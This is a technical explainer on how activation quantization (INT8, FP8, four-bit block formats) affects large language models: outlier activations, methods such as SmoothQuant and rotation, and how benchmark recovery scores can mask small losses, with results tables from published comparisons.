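# Does activation quantization cost large language models abilities that benchmark scores miss?

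## What is rounded, and how a benchmark score could hide a loss

Activation quantization makes a large language model cheaper to run by rounding the numbers it computes while processing a text. The software that runs the model rounds them from the usual 16 bits to eight, or sometimes four, just before the multiplications that take up most of the computing time. Common chips multiply eight-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The eight-bit version usually scores within a point or so of the 16-bit original on standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Whether those scores miss a real loss of ability is harder to tell, and it depends on which numbers are rounded and what goes into a score.

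### One layer, two sets of numbers

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which it passes through many layers. Most of the computation happens in linear layers, which multiply two matrices, $Y = XW$. The matrix $W$ holds the layer's weights, which stay fixed after training. The matrix $X$ holds the activations, one row per token, which the model computes afresh for every text. To compute each number in $Y$, the chip multiplies a token's activations by the matching weights in one column of $W$ and adds the products.

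Rounding only the weights saves memory. A model with eight billion weights needs 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at four bits. But the multiplication gets no faster, because the activations still have 16 bits and the weights must be converted to match. Zhang and Yang (2026), for example, wrote a routine for a Huawei chip that converts four-bit weights back to 16 bits just before multiplying. Faster arithmetic requires rounding both the weights and the activations, as Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2023) explain in *SmoothQuant*. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (Wu, Judd and colleagues, 2020) lists eight-bit integer multiplication on NVIDIA's Turing chips as twice as fast as 16-bit, and four-bit as four times as fast.

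Suppose three activations are 0.50, −1.27 and 0.034. Eight-bit integers run from −127 to 127 in the usual symmetric scheme, so the software divides the largest magnitude, 1.27, by 127 to get a scale of 0.01. Dividing the activations by this scale and rounding gives the integers 50, −127 and 3. The third now stands for 0.03 instead of 0.034. The matching weights are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.254, which become 100, 50 and −127 with a scale of 0.002. The chip multiplies each pair of integers and adds the products to get 5,000 − 6,350 − 381 = −1,731. Multiplying this sum by both scales gives −0.0346, while the exact answer is −0.0356. The weights needed no rounding, so the whole error comes from rounding the third activation.

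In general, with bars for the integers and $\Delta$ for the scales,

$$y_{ij} \approx \Delta^{x}_{i}\,\Delta^{w}_{j} \sum_k \bar{x}_{ik}\,\bar{w}_{kj}.$$

The scales factor out of the sum, so nearly all the arithmetic uses integers. This works only if every activation in the sum shares one scale. That scale can cover one token's activations (per-token) or the whole activation matrix (per-tensor), and each column of weights can have its own scale (per-channel). The layer then converts its output back to a wider format, and the next linear layer rounds its input again.

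### W8A8, W4A16, W4A4

Labels such as W8A8 give the bits per weight and then the bits per activation. W8A8 uses eight bits for both, and W4A4 uses four for both. W4A16 is weight-only quantization, with four-bit weights and activations left at 16 bits. The baseline is the unquantized model, usually in a 16-bit format called BF16.

Which one an operator picks depends a good deal on traffic. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) point out that a model reads a prompt all at once, so its speed is limited by the chip's arithmetic, but writes its reply one token at a time, so its speed is limited by fetching weights from memory. W4A16 therefore suits a machine that serves one request at a time, while W8A8 makes the best use of a busy server. W4A4 could be faster still, but in 2024 Kurtić and colleagues wrote that it still reduced accuracy and lacked robust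 support in fast serving software. Support has since improved on some hardware. NVIDIA's *Working with Quantized Types* lists a four-bit floating-point type, FP4, though it restricts four-bit integers to weights.

The notation doesn't cover the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to compute them again. Serving software can round the cache separately, according to NVIDIA's *Speed up inference with SOTA quantization techniques in TRT-LLM*, so a model served with an eight-bit cache is not necessarily a W8A8 model.

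### Two eight-bit formats, and where the scale comes from

INT8, the integer format in the example above, has 255 usable values. They are evenly spaced, so the largest possible rounding error is the same for a large activation as for a tiny one.

FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format, which stores numbers in a form like scientific notation. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) recommends a variant named E4M3 for weights and activations. E4M3 has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits, and its largest value is 448. Neighbouring values are 32 apart near that maximum, an eighth apart between 1 and 2, and about 0.002 apart next to zero. The rounding error therefore shrinks along with the number, except very close to zero. FP8 still needs a scale to bring the activations into its range.

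In dynamic quantization, the software computes the scale from the activations while the model runs. In static quantization, engineers fix the scale beforehand by running sample texts through the model, a step called calibration. A fixed scale needs no computation at run time, but a text unlike the samples may produce activations beyond the range, which the software then clips to the largest value it can represent. Wu and colleagues recommended one precomputed scale per activation matrix in 2020, for speed. Per-token dynamic scales are common for current language models. *Compression Schemes*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source serving program vLLM, describes them as the best-performing choice for FP8 and says that simple rounding then needs no calibration data. Two models with the same W8A8 label can differ in whether their scales are static or dynamic, and a static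 one has the added risk of clipping on unusual input.

### What the standard suites contain

Many comparisons of quantized models rely on two test suites from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that the model-hosting company Hugging Face opened in 2023 and has since archived. Hugging Face replaced the first suite in June 2024. By then, according to the company's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, models had reached human level on several of the tests, some models had apparently trained on the questions, and some questions contained errors.

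| Suite | Benchmark | Task | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | MMLU | Knowledge of academic and professional subjects | Choice of 4 |
| First | ARC-Challenge | School science | Multiple choice |
| First | HellaSwag | Picking the sensible continuation of a passage | Choice of 4 |
| First | Winogrande | Working out what a word refers to | Choice of 2 |
| First | TruthfulQA | Questions that invite popular errors | Multiple choice |
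| First | GSM8K | School arithmetic in words | Short worked solution |
| Second | MMLU-Pro | Harder, cleaned-up MMLU | Choice of 10 |
| Second | GPQA | Graduate-level science | Choice of 4 |
| Second | BBH | 23 tasks in logic, language and arithmetic | Choice of 2 to 19 |
| Second | MuSR | Puzzles of about 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries | Choice of 2 to 5 |
| Second | MATH Level 5 | Hardest school-competition problems | Worked solution |
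| Second | IFEval | Obeying instructions such as "include keyword x" | Free text |

In most of the multiple-choice tests, the model doesn't write an answer. Instead, the test program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and counts the most probable one as its answer. This convention varies. For the first suite, Kurtić and colleagues had the models write out their answers to MMLU and ARC-Challenge. In the second suite, only MATH and IFEval require generated text. This limits what the suites can detect. When a model writes an answer, each mistake becomes part of the text it continues from and can lead to more mistakes, but a test that only compares probabilities can't show this buildup.

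Recovery is the quantized model's score as a percentage of the baseline's. If the baseline scores 80 and the quantized model 79.2, recovery is 99%. Recovery also depends on which score counts as zero. Random guessing on a four-choice test earns 25%, and Hugging Face rescaled the second suite so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100. A fall from 40% to 39% correct on GPQA is a recovery of 97.5% on the raw scores. After rescaling, the same results become 20 and 18.7, a recovery of 93%. The same recovery on the two suites can therefore reflect losses of quite different size.

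Perplexity is measured on ordinary text, without questions. The test program runs the model over the text and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities, so lower is better. If the model gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens.

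### Four ways a score can hide a loss

The loss may be smaller than the error bars as people usually compute them. If a model got 500 of 1,000 questions right before rounding and 480 after, an evaluator with error bars of more than two points would report no difference. Real error bars can be wider. A sample check in the vLLM documentation runs an FP8 model on 250 GSM8K questions and prints a score of 76.8%, plus or minus 2.7 points. For two such runs, treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 points.

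The two scores aren't independent, however, because both models answer the same questions. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that the uncertainty in their difference depends on how many questions flip, meaning that one version gets them right and the other wrong. With accuracy near 50% and one question in ten flipping, the usual method overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. In the invented example, the standard error would drop from 2.2 points to 1.0, and a two-point fall would be harder to attribute to chance.

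New right answers can also offset new wrong ones. On a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, a rounded model could lose 50 correct answers and gain 50 others, leaving its score the same although a tenth of its results had changed. It's debatable whether that is a loss. If the model was wavering on all 100 questions, rounding only changed its guesses. If it used to know the 50 answers it lost and guessed the 50 it gained, it has lost knowledge and the score doesn't reflect that. Multiple-choice tests can hide more of the loss, because a model that has forgotten the answers to 40 four-choice questions will still get about ten right by chance.

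A benchmark score can also hide a loss if the suite doesn't test the damaged ability. For example, a hypothetical quantized model could match the baseline on every test in the table but lose track of who owes what in a 200-page Polish contract. The two suites are almost entirely in English, and their longest puzzles, those of MuSR, run to about 1,000 words. Better statistics on the same questions can't reveal such a loss, so somebody has to build or borrow a test of the missing ability.

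Finally, the failure may be severe but too rare to move an average. Suppose one reply in 2,000 turns into endless repetition. That lowers accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a full run has roughly one chance in four of containing any such reply. But a program that calls the model 500 times per job would get at least one in about 22% of its jobs. Perplexity can miss rare failures too. If rounding made one token in every thousand a thousand times less probable and left the others alone, perplexity would only rise from 10 to 10.07.

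### Evidence about weights alone

Much of the published evidence on "quantized models" concerns weight-only quantization, especially W4A16. An ability that survives W4A16 may not survive W8A8, because W8A8 also rounds the activations. Although W4A16 stores weights in four bits instead of eight, NVIDIA rates the accuracy impact of a good W4A16 method as low and that of one W8A8 integer method as medium.

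A weight's rounding error is the same for every text, and engineers know it before anyone uses the model. Algorithms such as GPTQ can therefore run sample text through the model in advance and adjust the weights to make up for the rounding. An activation's rounding error depends on the text and changes with each token, so there is no time to make such adjustments while the model runs. Activations are also harder to round accurately, because a few of them are about a hundred times larger than most of the rest.

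A loss in a W4A16 model is weak evidence about the effect of eight-bit activations, and a loss in a W8A8 model could come from its weights. The clean comparison is between W8A16 and W8A8 versions of one model with identical weights, so that only the activations differ, but few studies include it. The number after the A shows which kind of model a study tested. The name of the algorithm doesn't, since vLLM's *Compression Schemes* uses GPTQ to round the weights of both W4A16 and W8A8 models.

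## How rounding damages activations: outliers, step sizes and number formats

The largest activation in a group determines how coarse the rounding is for all the others. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, write the usual integer method, symmetric round-to-nearest, as

$$Q(x)_j = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(x_j/\Delta),\, -q,\, q\big), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\alpha \max_j |x_j|}{q}, \qquad q = 2^{b-1}-1.$$

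Here $b$ is the number of bits, so $q$ is 127 for INT8 and 7 for INT4. The clipping ratio $\alpha$ is normally 1, which puts the activation largest in magnitude on $q$ or $-q$. Rounding then moves every other activation by at most half a step, $\Delta/2$, and any activation smaller in magnitude than half a step becomes zero. Researchers call that range around zero the deadzone.

The largest activation is the only one that affects the scale $\Delta$. If it doubles, the step size doubles, and so does the largest possible rounding error for all the other activations.

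### A token with one outlier

If a token has the activations 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 60, the INT8 step is 60/127, or about 0.47. The first two values are less than half a step, so they round to 0, while 0.3 rounds up to a full step, 0.47.

The largest value in FP8's E4M3 format is 448, so the scale is 60/448, or 0.134. Dividing the three small values by this scale gives 0.747, 1.493 and 2.24, which round to the nearest FP8 values, 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25. All three are then about 0.4% too large. The small error is partly luck, because rounding to E4M3 can change a value by up to 6%, but none of the three was close to rounding to zero.

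| True value | INT8 | FP8 | INT4 | INT8 without the 60 | FP8 without the 60 | INT4 without the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1004 | 0 | 0.0992 | 0.0964 | 0.0857 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2009 | 0 | 0.2008 | 0.1929 | 0.2143 |
| 0.3 | 0.4724 | 0.3013 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | – | – | – |

Without the 60, INT8 is the more accurate format. Its step shrinks to 0.0024 and its errors stay below 1%, while FP8 is off by 3.6% on both 0.1 and 0.2. FP8 uses most of its values for numbers far smaller than the maximum, and this token no longer contains such numbers. Between a third of the maximum and the maximum, FP8 has 13 values and INT8 has 85.

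INT4 rounds all three small values to zero when the 60 is present, because its step is then 8.6. Even without the 60, it rounds 0.1 to 0.086, an error of 14%.

The size of the deadzone, the range of values that round to zero, explains much of this. INT8 rounds a value to zero if its magnitude is below 1/254 of the largest in the group. The threshold is 1/14 for INT4 and about 1/459,000 for E4M3. If the outliers are a hundred times larger than a typical activation, the typical activation is just over one step in INT8, but INT4 rounds it to zero.

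### When integers beat floating point

The better format depends on how far the largest value stands above the rest. The crest factor $\kappa$ measures this. It is the largest absolute value in a group divided by the group's root-mean-square. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, use it to estimate the error of each format. In an integer format the errors spread roughly evenly between $-\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/2$, so their mean square is $\Delta^2/12$. Since $\Delta$ is the largest value divided by $q$, the typical error relative to the typical activation is

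$$\frac{\kappa}{q\sqrt{12}}.$$

At a crest factor of 4, this comes to 0.9% for INT8 and 16% for INT4. At a crest factor of 20, the INT8 error rises to 4.5%. The FP8 error is about 2.5% in both cases because it scales with the size of each number. The two eight-bit formats therefore have about the same error at a crest factor of 11. Chen and colleagues put the crossover lower, at 7.55, because they assume scales that can only be powers of two and so are usually larger than necessary.

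They also measured crest factors in the weights, activations and training gradients of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. When a whole row of numbers shared one scale, the median was 6.2, the upper quartile was 12 and the maximum was 60. Chen and colleagues conclude from the upper quartile that floating point is better in most such cases. At eight bits, however, the median is below the crossover, where integer formats do better, so FP8's advantage comes from the minority of matrices with large outliers.

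### Where the outliers come from

Language models have two kinds of outlier. The first is the outlier channel, a position in the list of activations where the value is large for nearly every token. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports about 150,000 outliers per text in a model with 6.7 billion weights, all in six channels. Smaller models had outliers in only some layers. The model depends on these channels. Setting them to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for the same number of random channels.

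The second kind is the massive activation, an enormous number in one channel of one token. These occur in the hidden state, the running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found at most four of them in LLaMA2-7B's hidden state. The largest had a magnitude of 2,622, while the median magnitude across the hidden state was 0.2. The massive activations were always in the same two channels, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared suddenly in the second layer and kept nearly the same value until the thirtieth.

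Sun and colleagues set these four numbers to zero in the layer where they first appear. Perplexity went from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. When the researchers instead set the four numbers to their average values, neither perplexity nor accuracy changed noticeably. The model therefore needs the massive activations as constants, but they carry almost no information about the text.

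Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them contained a massive activation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) nevertheless treats the two as one phenomenon, tracing massive activations back to the outlier channels of Dettmers and colleagues.

Massive activations are closely tied to attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier tokens. Tokens that have them, called attention sinks, attract most of the attention in later layers regardless of the text. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes one explanation, that some parts of the attention mechanism learn to do nothing for certain tokens. Attention weights must add up to one, so a part that should contribute nothing has to put its weight on a token with little content. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*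 (2026), the very high activations start in the early layers, where unusually large weights produce them. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state rather than replacing it, so the outliers persist through the later layers. *CodeQuant* (2026) describes the same problem in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

Newer models still have both kinds of outlier. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B has values above 1,000 in two channels of the first token, and other channels that are high for all tokens. A model trained for the same paper with an altered normalization step had fewer outliers and degraded less when quantized. Outliers therefore depend partly on how developers build and train a model, and two models of the same size can tolerate rounding differently.

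### Who shares a scale with the outlier

With a per-tensor scale, a single massive activation makes the rounding coarser for every token in the text. In the LLaMA2-7B hidden state, the INT8 step would be 2,622/127, or about 21, and all but about the hundred largest numbers would round to zero. Software normally rounds the inputs of the linear layers, not the hidden state. But the normalization before most of these layers divides all of a token's values by the same number, which doesn't shrink the largest one relative to the others.

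A per-token scale confines that damage to the few tokens with massive activations. It does little about outlier channels, because every token has them. A per-channel scale would fix this by giving each outlier channel its own large step and every other channel a small one. But the chip can't use per-channel scales, because each sum in the matrix multiplication runs across the channels and needs a single activation scale.

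Xiao and colleagues simulated INT8 quantization with all three kinds of activation scale on OPT-66B, an open model from 2022, and averaged its accuracy over four benchmarks. The 16-bit model scored 69.5%. The INT8 version scored 33.1% with per-tensor scales, 32.9% with per-token scales, and 69.4% with per-channel scales, which are impractical. Eight bits were therefore enough for this model when each channel had its own scale, and nearly all of the loss came from ordinary channels sharing a step size with outlier channels.

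### Removing, shrinking and spreading outliers

#### Keeping outlier columns at 16 bits

Dettmers and colleagues kept outlier channels out of the INT8 multiplication. While the model runs, their software finds every channel with a value above 6, multiplies those channels at 16 bits and the rest in INT8, and adds the two results. In the example token, the 60 would be multiplied at 16 bits, and the other three values would get the fine step of 0.0024. In models of up to 13 billion weights, at most seven channels were multiplied at 16 bits. On the 13-billion-weight model, plain INT8 with a scale for each token raised perplexity from 12.45 to 16.48, and splitting the multiplication brought it back to 12.45. But separating the channels at run time is awkward on chips built for large uniform multiplications, and it could make models below 6.7 billion weights slower than their 16-bit originals.

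#### Moving the scale into the weights

SmoothQuant, the method of Xiao and colleagues, makes the outliers smaller before rounding. It divides each activation channel $j$ by a factor $s_j$ and multiplies the matching row of weights by the same factor, so the product stays the same:

$$Y = \big(X\,\mathrm{diag}(s)^{-1}\big)\big(\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W\big), \qquad s_j = \frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}}.$$

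In this formula $\alpha$ sets how much of the difficulty moves to the weights, and is not the clipping ratio. A value of 0.5 suits most of the models Xiao and colleagues tested. They estimate the activation maxima beforehand from 512 sample sentences and build the division into the preceding layer, so the division adds little or no computation at run time.

Suppose the largest weight in every row is 0.6, and the example token has the largest activation in each channel. The factor for the fourth channel is then $\sqrt{60/0.6}$, or 10. Its activation falls from 60 to 6, and its largest weight rises from 0.6 to 6. The other three activations become 0.24, 0.35 and 0.42. The new INT8 step is 6/127, or 0.047, so all three now have rounding errors below 5%, whereas two of them rounded to zero before.

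This makes the weights harder to round. Their largest value is now 6, while the other rows reach only 0.24 to 0.42, so most weights have fewer than ten steps on each side of zero instead of 127. *DFRot* (2024) makes the general objection that scaling moves the outliers to the weights without removing them. Eight bits provide enough steps to split the difficulty between weights and activations. Kurtić and colleagues used SmoothQuant for their INT8 version of the 70-billion-weight Llama-3.1 after simpler INT8 rounding caused noticeable losses. Four bits provide too few steps. In a comparison in *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024), LLaMA2-7B has a perplexity of 83 at W4A4 with SmoothQuant, against 5.47 for the 16-bit model.

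#### Rotation

QuaRot spreads each outlier over all the channels. It multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix $R$, a matrix whose transpose undoes it, so that $RR^{\top} = I$. Multiplying the weights by the transpose leaves the layer's output unchanged before rounding:

$$(XR)(R^{\top}W) = X(RR^{\top})W = XW.$$

The software then rounds $XR$ and $R^{\top}W$ instead of $X$ and $W$. Ashkboos and colleagues use Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. For four channels, one such matrix is

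$$R = \frac{1}{2}\begin{bmatrix} 1&1&1&1\\ 1&-1&1&-1\\ 1&1&-1&-1\\ 1&-1&-1&1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The rotation turns the example token into 30.3, −29.9, −30.0 and 29.8, which halves the INT8 step to 0.24. Rounding these four numbers and rotating them back gives 0.12, 0.12, 0.36 and 60.0. That is better than the 0, 0, 0.47 and 60 produced by rounding without rotation, but still inaccurate.

The benefit grows with the number of channels. In a layer with 4,096 channels, each entry of the matrix is 1/64 or −1/64, so a single activation of 60 adds or subtracts only 0.94 in each channel. If the other activations are small, the INT8 step falls from 0.47 to about 0.01.

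Most of the rotation adds no computation at run time, because Ashkboos and colleagues multiply it into the weights beforehand. Each layer then outputs an already rotated hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. The normalization between them still works because rotation doesn't change a vector's length. A few activations inside each layer must still be rotated while the model runs, which a fast algorithm does in about $d \log_2 d$ operations for $d$ channels. Later methods such as SpinQuant train the rotation matrix instead of choosing it at random.

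Rotation removes most of the trouble with outliers, but INT4 still has only 15 values to round to. With rotation, plain rounding and a KV cache of the same width, LLaMA2-7B had a perplexity of 5.50 in INT8 W8A8 and 8.37 in INT4 W4A4, compared with 5.47 at 16 bits. Using GPTQ for the weights lowered the INT4 figure to 6.10.

#### Clipping

An engineer can also set the clipping ratio below 1. At 0.9, the value that Ashkboos and colleagues use for activations, the step shrinks by 10% and the mean-square rounding error of the unclipped values falls by 19%, but the software reduces every value above 90% of the maximum to that level. This works well if few values are near the maximum and none is far above the others.

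Clipping works badly on a large outlier. In the example token, 0.1 rounds to zero in INT8 unless the step is below 0.2, which would require clipping the 60 to about 25. Models depend on their outlier channels and massive activations, so the harm from an error that large may outweigh the benefit of preserving the small values. Clipping is therefore more useful after rotation has removed the extremes.

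### Four-bit formats with small blocks

Newer chips can give every small block of numbers its own scale, so an outlier coarsens the rounding only for the other numbers in its block. The chip computes a partial sum for each block, applies the block's scales and then adds the partial sums.

The two main formats are MXFP4, an open industry standard, and NVFP4, from NVIDIA. Both store each number as a four-bit floating-point value with a magnitude of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. MXFP4 groups numbers into blocks of 32 and NVFP4 into blocks of 16, and the numbers in each block share an eight-bit scale. *MXCode* (2026) calculates that, with the scale included, MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 uses 4.5.

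The formats also allow different scales. An MXFP4 scale must be a power of two. NVFP4 stores its scales in E4M3, which is much finer but covers a narrower range, so it adds one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix, as *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains.

For a block whose largest values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the ideal scale is 0.3/6, or 0.05, which would make all three exact. The smallest power of two that avoids clipping is 0.0625. With that scale, MXFP4 stores the values as 0.094, 0.188 and 0.25, so even the largest is 17% off. NVFP4 can use a scale of 0.0508, which gets all three within 2%.

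*Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov et al., 2025) compared the formats on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by simulating the rounding of both weights and activations. Its recovery figures are averages over MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag and Winogrande. NVINT4 and MXINT4 are experimental formats that use the same blocks and scales as NVFP4 and MXFP4 but store four-bit integers. The INT4 row uses blocks of 32 with 16-bit scales. MR-GPTQ, the paper's own method, combines rotation within blocks with a version of GPTQ for the weights.

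| Format | Bits | Plain rounding | With rotation | MR-GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | W8A8 | 99.7% | – | – |
| FP8 | W8A8 | 99.6% | – | – |
| NVINT4 | W4A4 | 95.2% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| NVFP4 | W4A4 | 94.7% | 93.8% | 96.1% |
| INT4 | W4A4 | 92.6% | 94.7% | – |
| MXFP4 | W4A4 | 87.8% | 89.3% | 93.3% |
| MXINT4 | W4A4 | 79.9% | 84.0% | 91.9% |

Rotation helps every four-bit format here except NVFP4. Egiazarian and colleagues explain this by NVFP4's block size and the precision of its scales. NVFP4 reproduces the largest value in each block almost exactly, and rotation removes that advantage by spreading the error evenly over the block. Unrotated activations are mostly small, with a few large values. In blocks of 16, they also round more accurately than rotated activations, which follow a bell-shaped distribution, but in larger blocks they round less accurately. The effect is small, though,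 and Egiazarian and colleagues put the seed-to-seed variation of the NVFP4 results at about 0.3 points.

Chen and colleagues reached similar conclusions by comparing the next-token probabilities of quantized models with those of the originals, using 12 models from 0.6 to 235 billion weights. In blocks of 32 values, eight-bit integers gave probabilities closer to the original's than FP8 did on all 12 models, since few blocks that small have a high crest factor. At four bits, floating point was closer on all 12. After rotation, NVINT4 was closer than NVFP4 on all 12, while MXFP4 was still closer than MXINT4.

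### What the arithmetic predicts

FP8 should withstand outliers better than INT8, especially when many activations share a scale. Micikevicius and colleagues tested both formats early on with per-tensor activation scales, the riskiest choice. On a GPT-3-style model with 1.3 billion weights, INT8 W8A8 raised perplexity from 10.19 to 12.74, while FP8 raised it only to 10.29. With finer scales or smaller outliers, the gap should close or reverse, and in the comparison by Egiazarian and colleagues the two formats performed almost equally well.

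Quantizing activations to four bits should be much harder than quantizing them to eight, because an INT4 step is 127/7, or about 18, times as wide as an INT8 step for the same activations. Better scales, rotation and small blocks can make up part of the difference, but even the best W4A4 result in the table loses about ten times as much as plain INT8.

It is less clear how much of the loss from four-bit rounding comes from the activations. In *Activation Outliers Matter*, Rahman, Taghian Jazi and colleagues (2026) applied rounding while training two models that handle images or video. Four-bit weights with eight-bit activations raised the training loss by 0.7 to 0.8%, while MXFP4 for both raised it by about 7%, so most of the damage came from the activations. Egiazarian and colleagues rounded a text model after training and found that weights and activations contributed about equally. Rounding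 during training may account for some of the difference, because it lets the weights adapt.

The arithmetic can't predict which abilities suffer. It gives the size of the error in each activation, and a standard approximation, which Sathyanarayanan and Xu set out, turns that into an expected rise in the model's average loss on running text:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \sum_j F_j\,\varepsilon_j^2.$$

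Here $\varepsilon_j$ is the error in activation $j$, and $F_j$ is how sensitive the loss is to that activation. The result is one number for all text, so slightly worse predictions of common words could give the same number as the loss of many rare facts. The approximation also treats the error as random noise, whereas the deadzone always pushes small activations to zero. An ability that depends on many small activations together could suffer far more than the formula implies.

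## What benchmark comparisons find across formats and model sizes

Kurtić and colleagues ran the largest published comparison, with over 500,000 evaluations of Meta's Llama-3.1-Instruct models at 8, 70 and 405 billion weights (8B, 70B and 405B). Two years later, *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) still calls it the most comprehensive evaluation. Kurtić and colleagues conclude that FP8 W8A8 is essentially lossless, that well-tuned INT8 W8A8 loses 1 to 3% per task, and that weight-only W4A16 does about as well as INT8. The average scores support these conclusions, but the individual test scores also show a small, fairly consistent decline for INT8 at 70B and 405B that is easy to miss in the averages.

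### The recipes

All three recipes apply only to the linear layers inside the model's repeated blocks. The KV cache, the input embeddings and the output layer stay at 16 bits.

FP8 is the simplest format. Kurtić and colleagues round weights and activations to the nearest FP8 value, using one scale per weight column and a dynamic scale for each token's activations.

Their INT8 recipe uses the same arrangement of scales but adjusts the weights with GPTQ. Random tokens were good enough for calibrating the 8B model, but the larger models needed real text. Only the 70B model also needed SmoothQuant.

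For W4A16 they also used GPTQ, with one scale per group of 128 weights and a clipping point that minimizes the mean-square error.

They tuned these choices on the first Open LLM Leaderboard suite and checked the result on the second, which is therefore a fairer test. The second suite is also harder. The table shows the recovery of each suite's average score. Its last column shows how many of the 13 individual scores (seven in the first suite, six in the second) fell below, equalled or exceeded the baseline's.

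| Model | Format | First suite | Second suite | Below / equal / above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | FP8 W8A8 | 99.3% | 101.2% | 10 / 0 / 3 |
| 8B | INT8 W8A8 | 100.3% | 101.5% | 4 / 1 / 8 |
| 8B | INT4 W4A16 | 98.7% | 96.1% | 11 / 0 / 2 |
| 70B | FP8 W8A8 | 99.7% | 100.0% | 9 / 1 / 3 |
| 70B | INT8 W8A8 | 99.9% | 97.3% | 11 / 0 / 2 |
| 70B | INT4 W4A16 | 99.5% | 97.4% | 12 / 0 / 1 |
| 405B | FP8 W8A8 | 100.1% | 99.9% | 5 / 4 / 4 |
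| 405B | INT8 W8A8 | 99.3% | 98.3% | 12 / 0 / 1 |
| 405B | INT4 W4A16 | 100.0% | 98.9% | 7 / 1 / 5 |

If rounding only changed which guesses were correct, scores would rise about as often as they fell. INT8 scores at 70B and 405B fell 23 times and rose 3 times. Most of these drops are under a point, and none is convincing on its own. FP8 scores also fell more often than they rose, 24 times against 10, so FP8 may also cause a loss, though a tiny one. The 8B model in FP8 scored lower on all seven tests of the first suite, by 0.2 to 1.2 points.

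These counts are only suggestive. The 13 scores aren't independent, since MMLU appears twice with different prompts. Each size also has only one baseline, and if its scores were high by chance, every quantized version would seem to have declined. But that should make all formats look worse, and at 405B, FP8 shows no clear direction while INT8 scores lower on nearly everything.

### How recovery misleads

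Recovery is the quantized model's score divided by the baseline score, so noise affects it more when the baseline is low. If chance moves a score by one point, recovery changes by 1.25 percentage points at a baseline of 80 and by 27 percentage points at a baseline of 3.7.

The second suite does have baselines that low, because its rescaled scores count guessing as zero. On GPQA, the 8B baseline has a rescaled score of 3.7 and the FP8 version 5.7, a recovery of 156% when computed from the unrounded scores. The share of correct answers rose from 27.8% to 29.3%, on a test where guessing earns 25%. On the 448 questions of GPQA's main set, the difference would be about seven questions.

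GPQA accounts for the whole apparent gain of FP8 at 8B. Without it, recovery on the second suite drops from 101.2% to 100.0% for FP8 and from 101.5% to 100.5% for INT8. The averaging method also matters. Kurtić and colleagues average the scores before dividing, which limits GPQA's distortion. Averaging the six separate recoveries instead would give FP8 an implausible 110% at 8B and lower INT8 at 70B from 97.3% to 95.0%.

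If rounding had no effect on ability, about half of the recoveries would be above 100% by chance, so a recovery above 100% is not evidence that rounding improves a model.

Kurtić and colleagues know about the problem with low baselines, so they report the second suite's lowest recovery only among tasks where the baseline scores above 40. That minimum is 98.4% for FP8 (BBH at 70B) and 97.8% for INT8 (MMLU-Pro at 405B). The cutoff makes sense for GPQA and for MuSR, the long puzzles, where even large models are not far above guessing. But it keeps only seven of the 18 combinations of task and model size, and only one of the six at 8B.

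The cutoff also removes MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems on which a low baseline doesn't mean guessing, because picking answers at random wouldn't solve them. The 405B baseline on this test is 38.9, just under the cutoff. Including the test lowers the worst INT8 recovery at 405B from 97.8% to 91.9%.

### Where the INT8 loss falls

| Second-suite test | 70B BF16 | 70B FP8 | 70B INT8 | 405B BF16 | 405B FP8 | 405B INT8 |
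|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 86.4 | 87.6 | 86.6 | 87.7 | 86.8 | 86.9 |
| BBH | 55.8 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 67.0 | 67.1 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 | 59.7 | 59.4 | 58.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 26.1 | 28.0 | 23.9 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MuSR | 18.1 | 17.2 | 16.8 | 19.5 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
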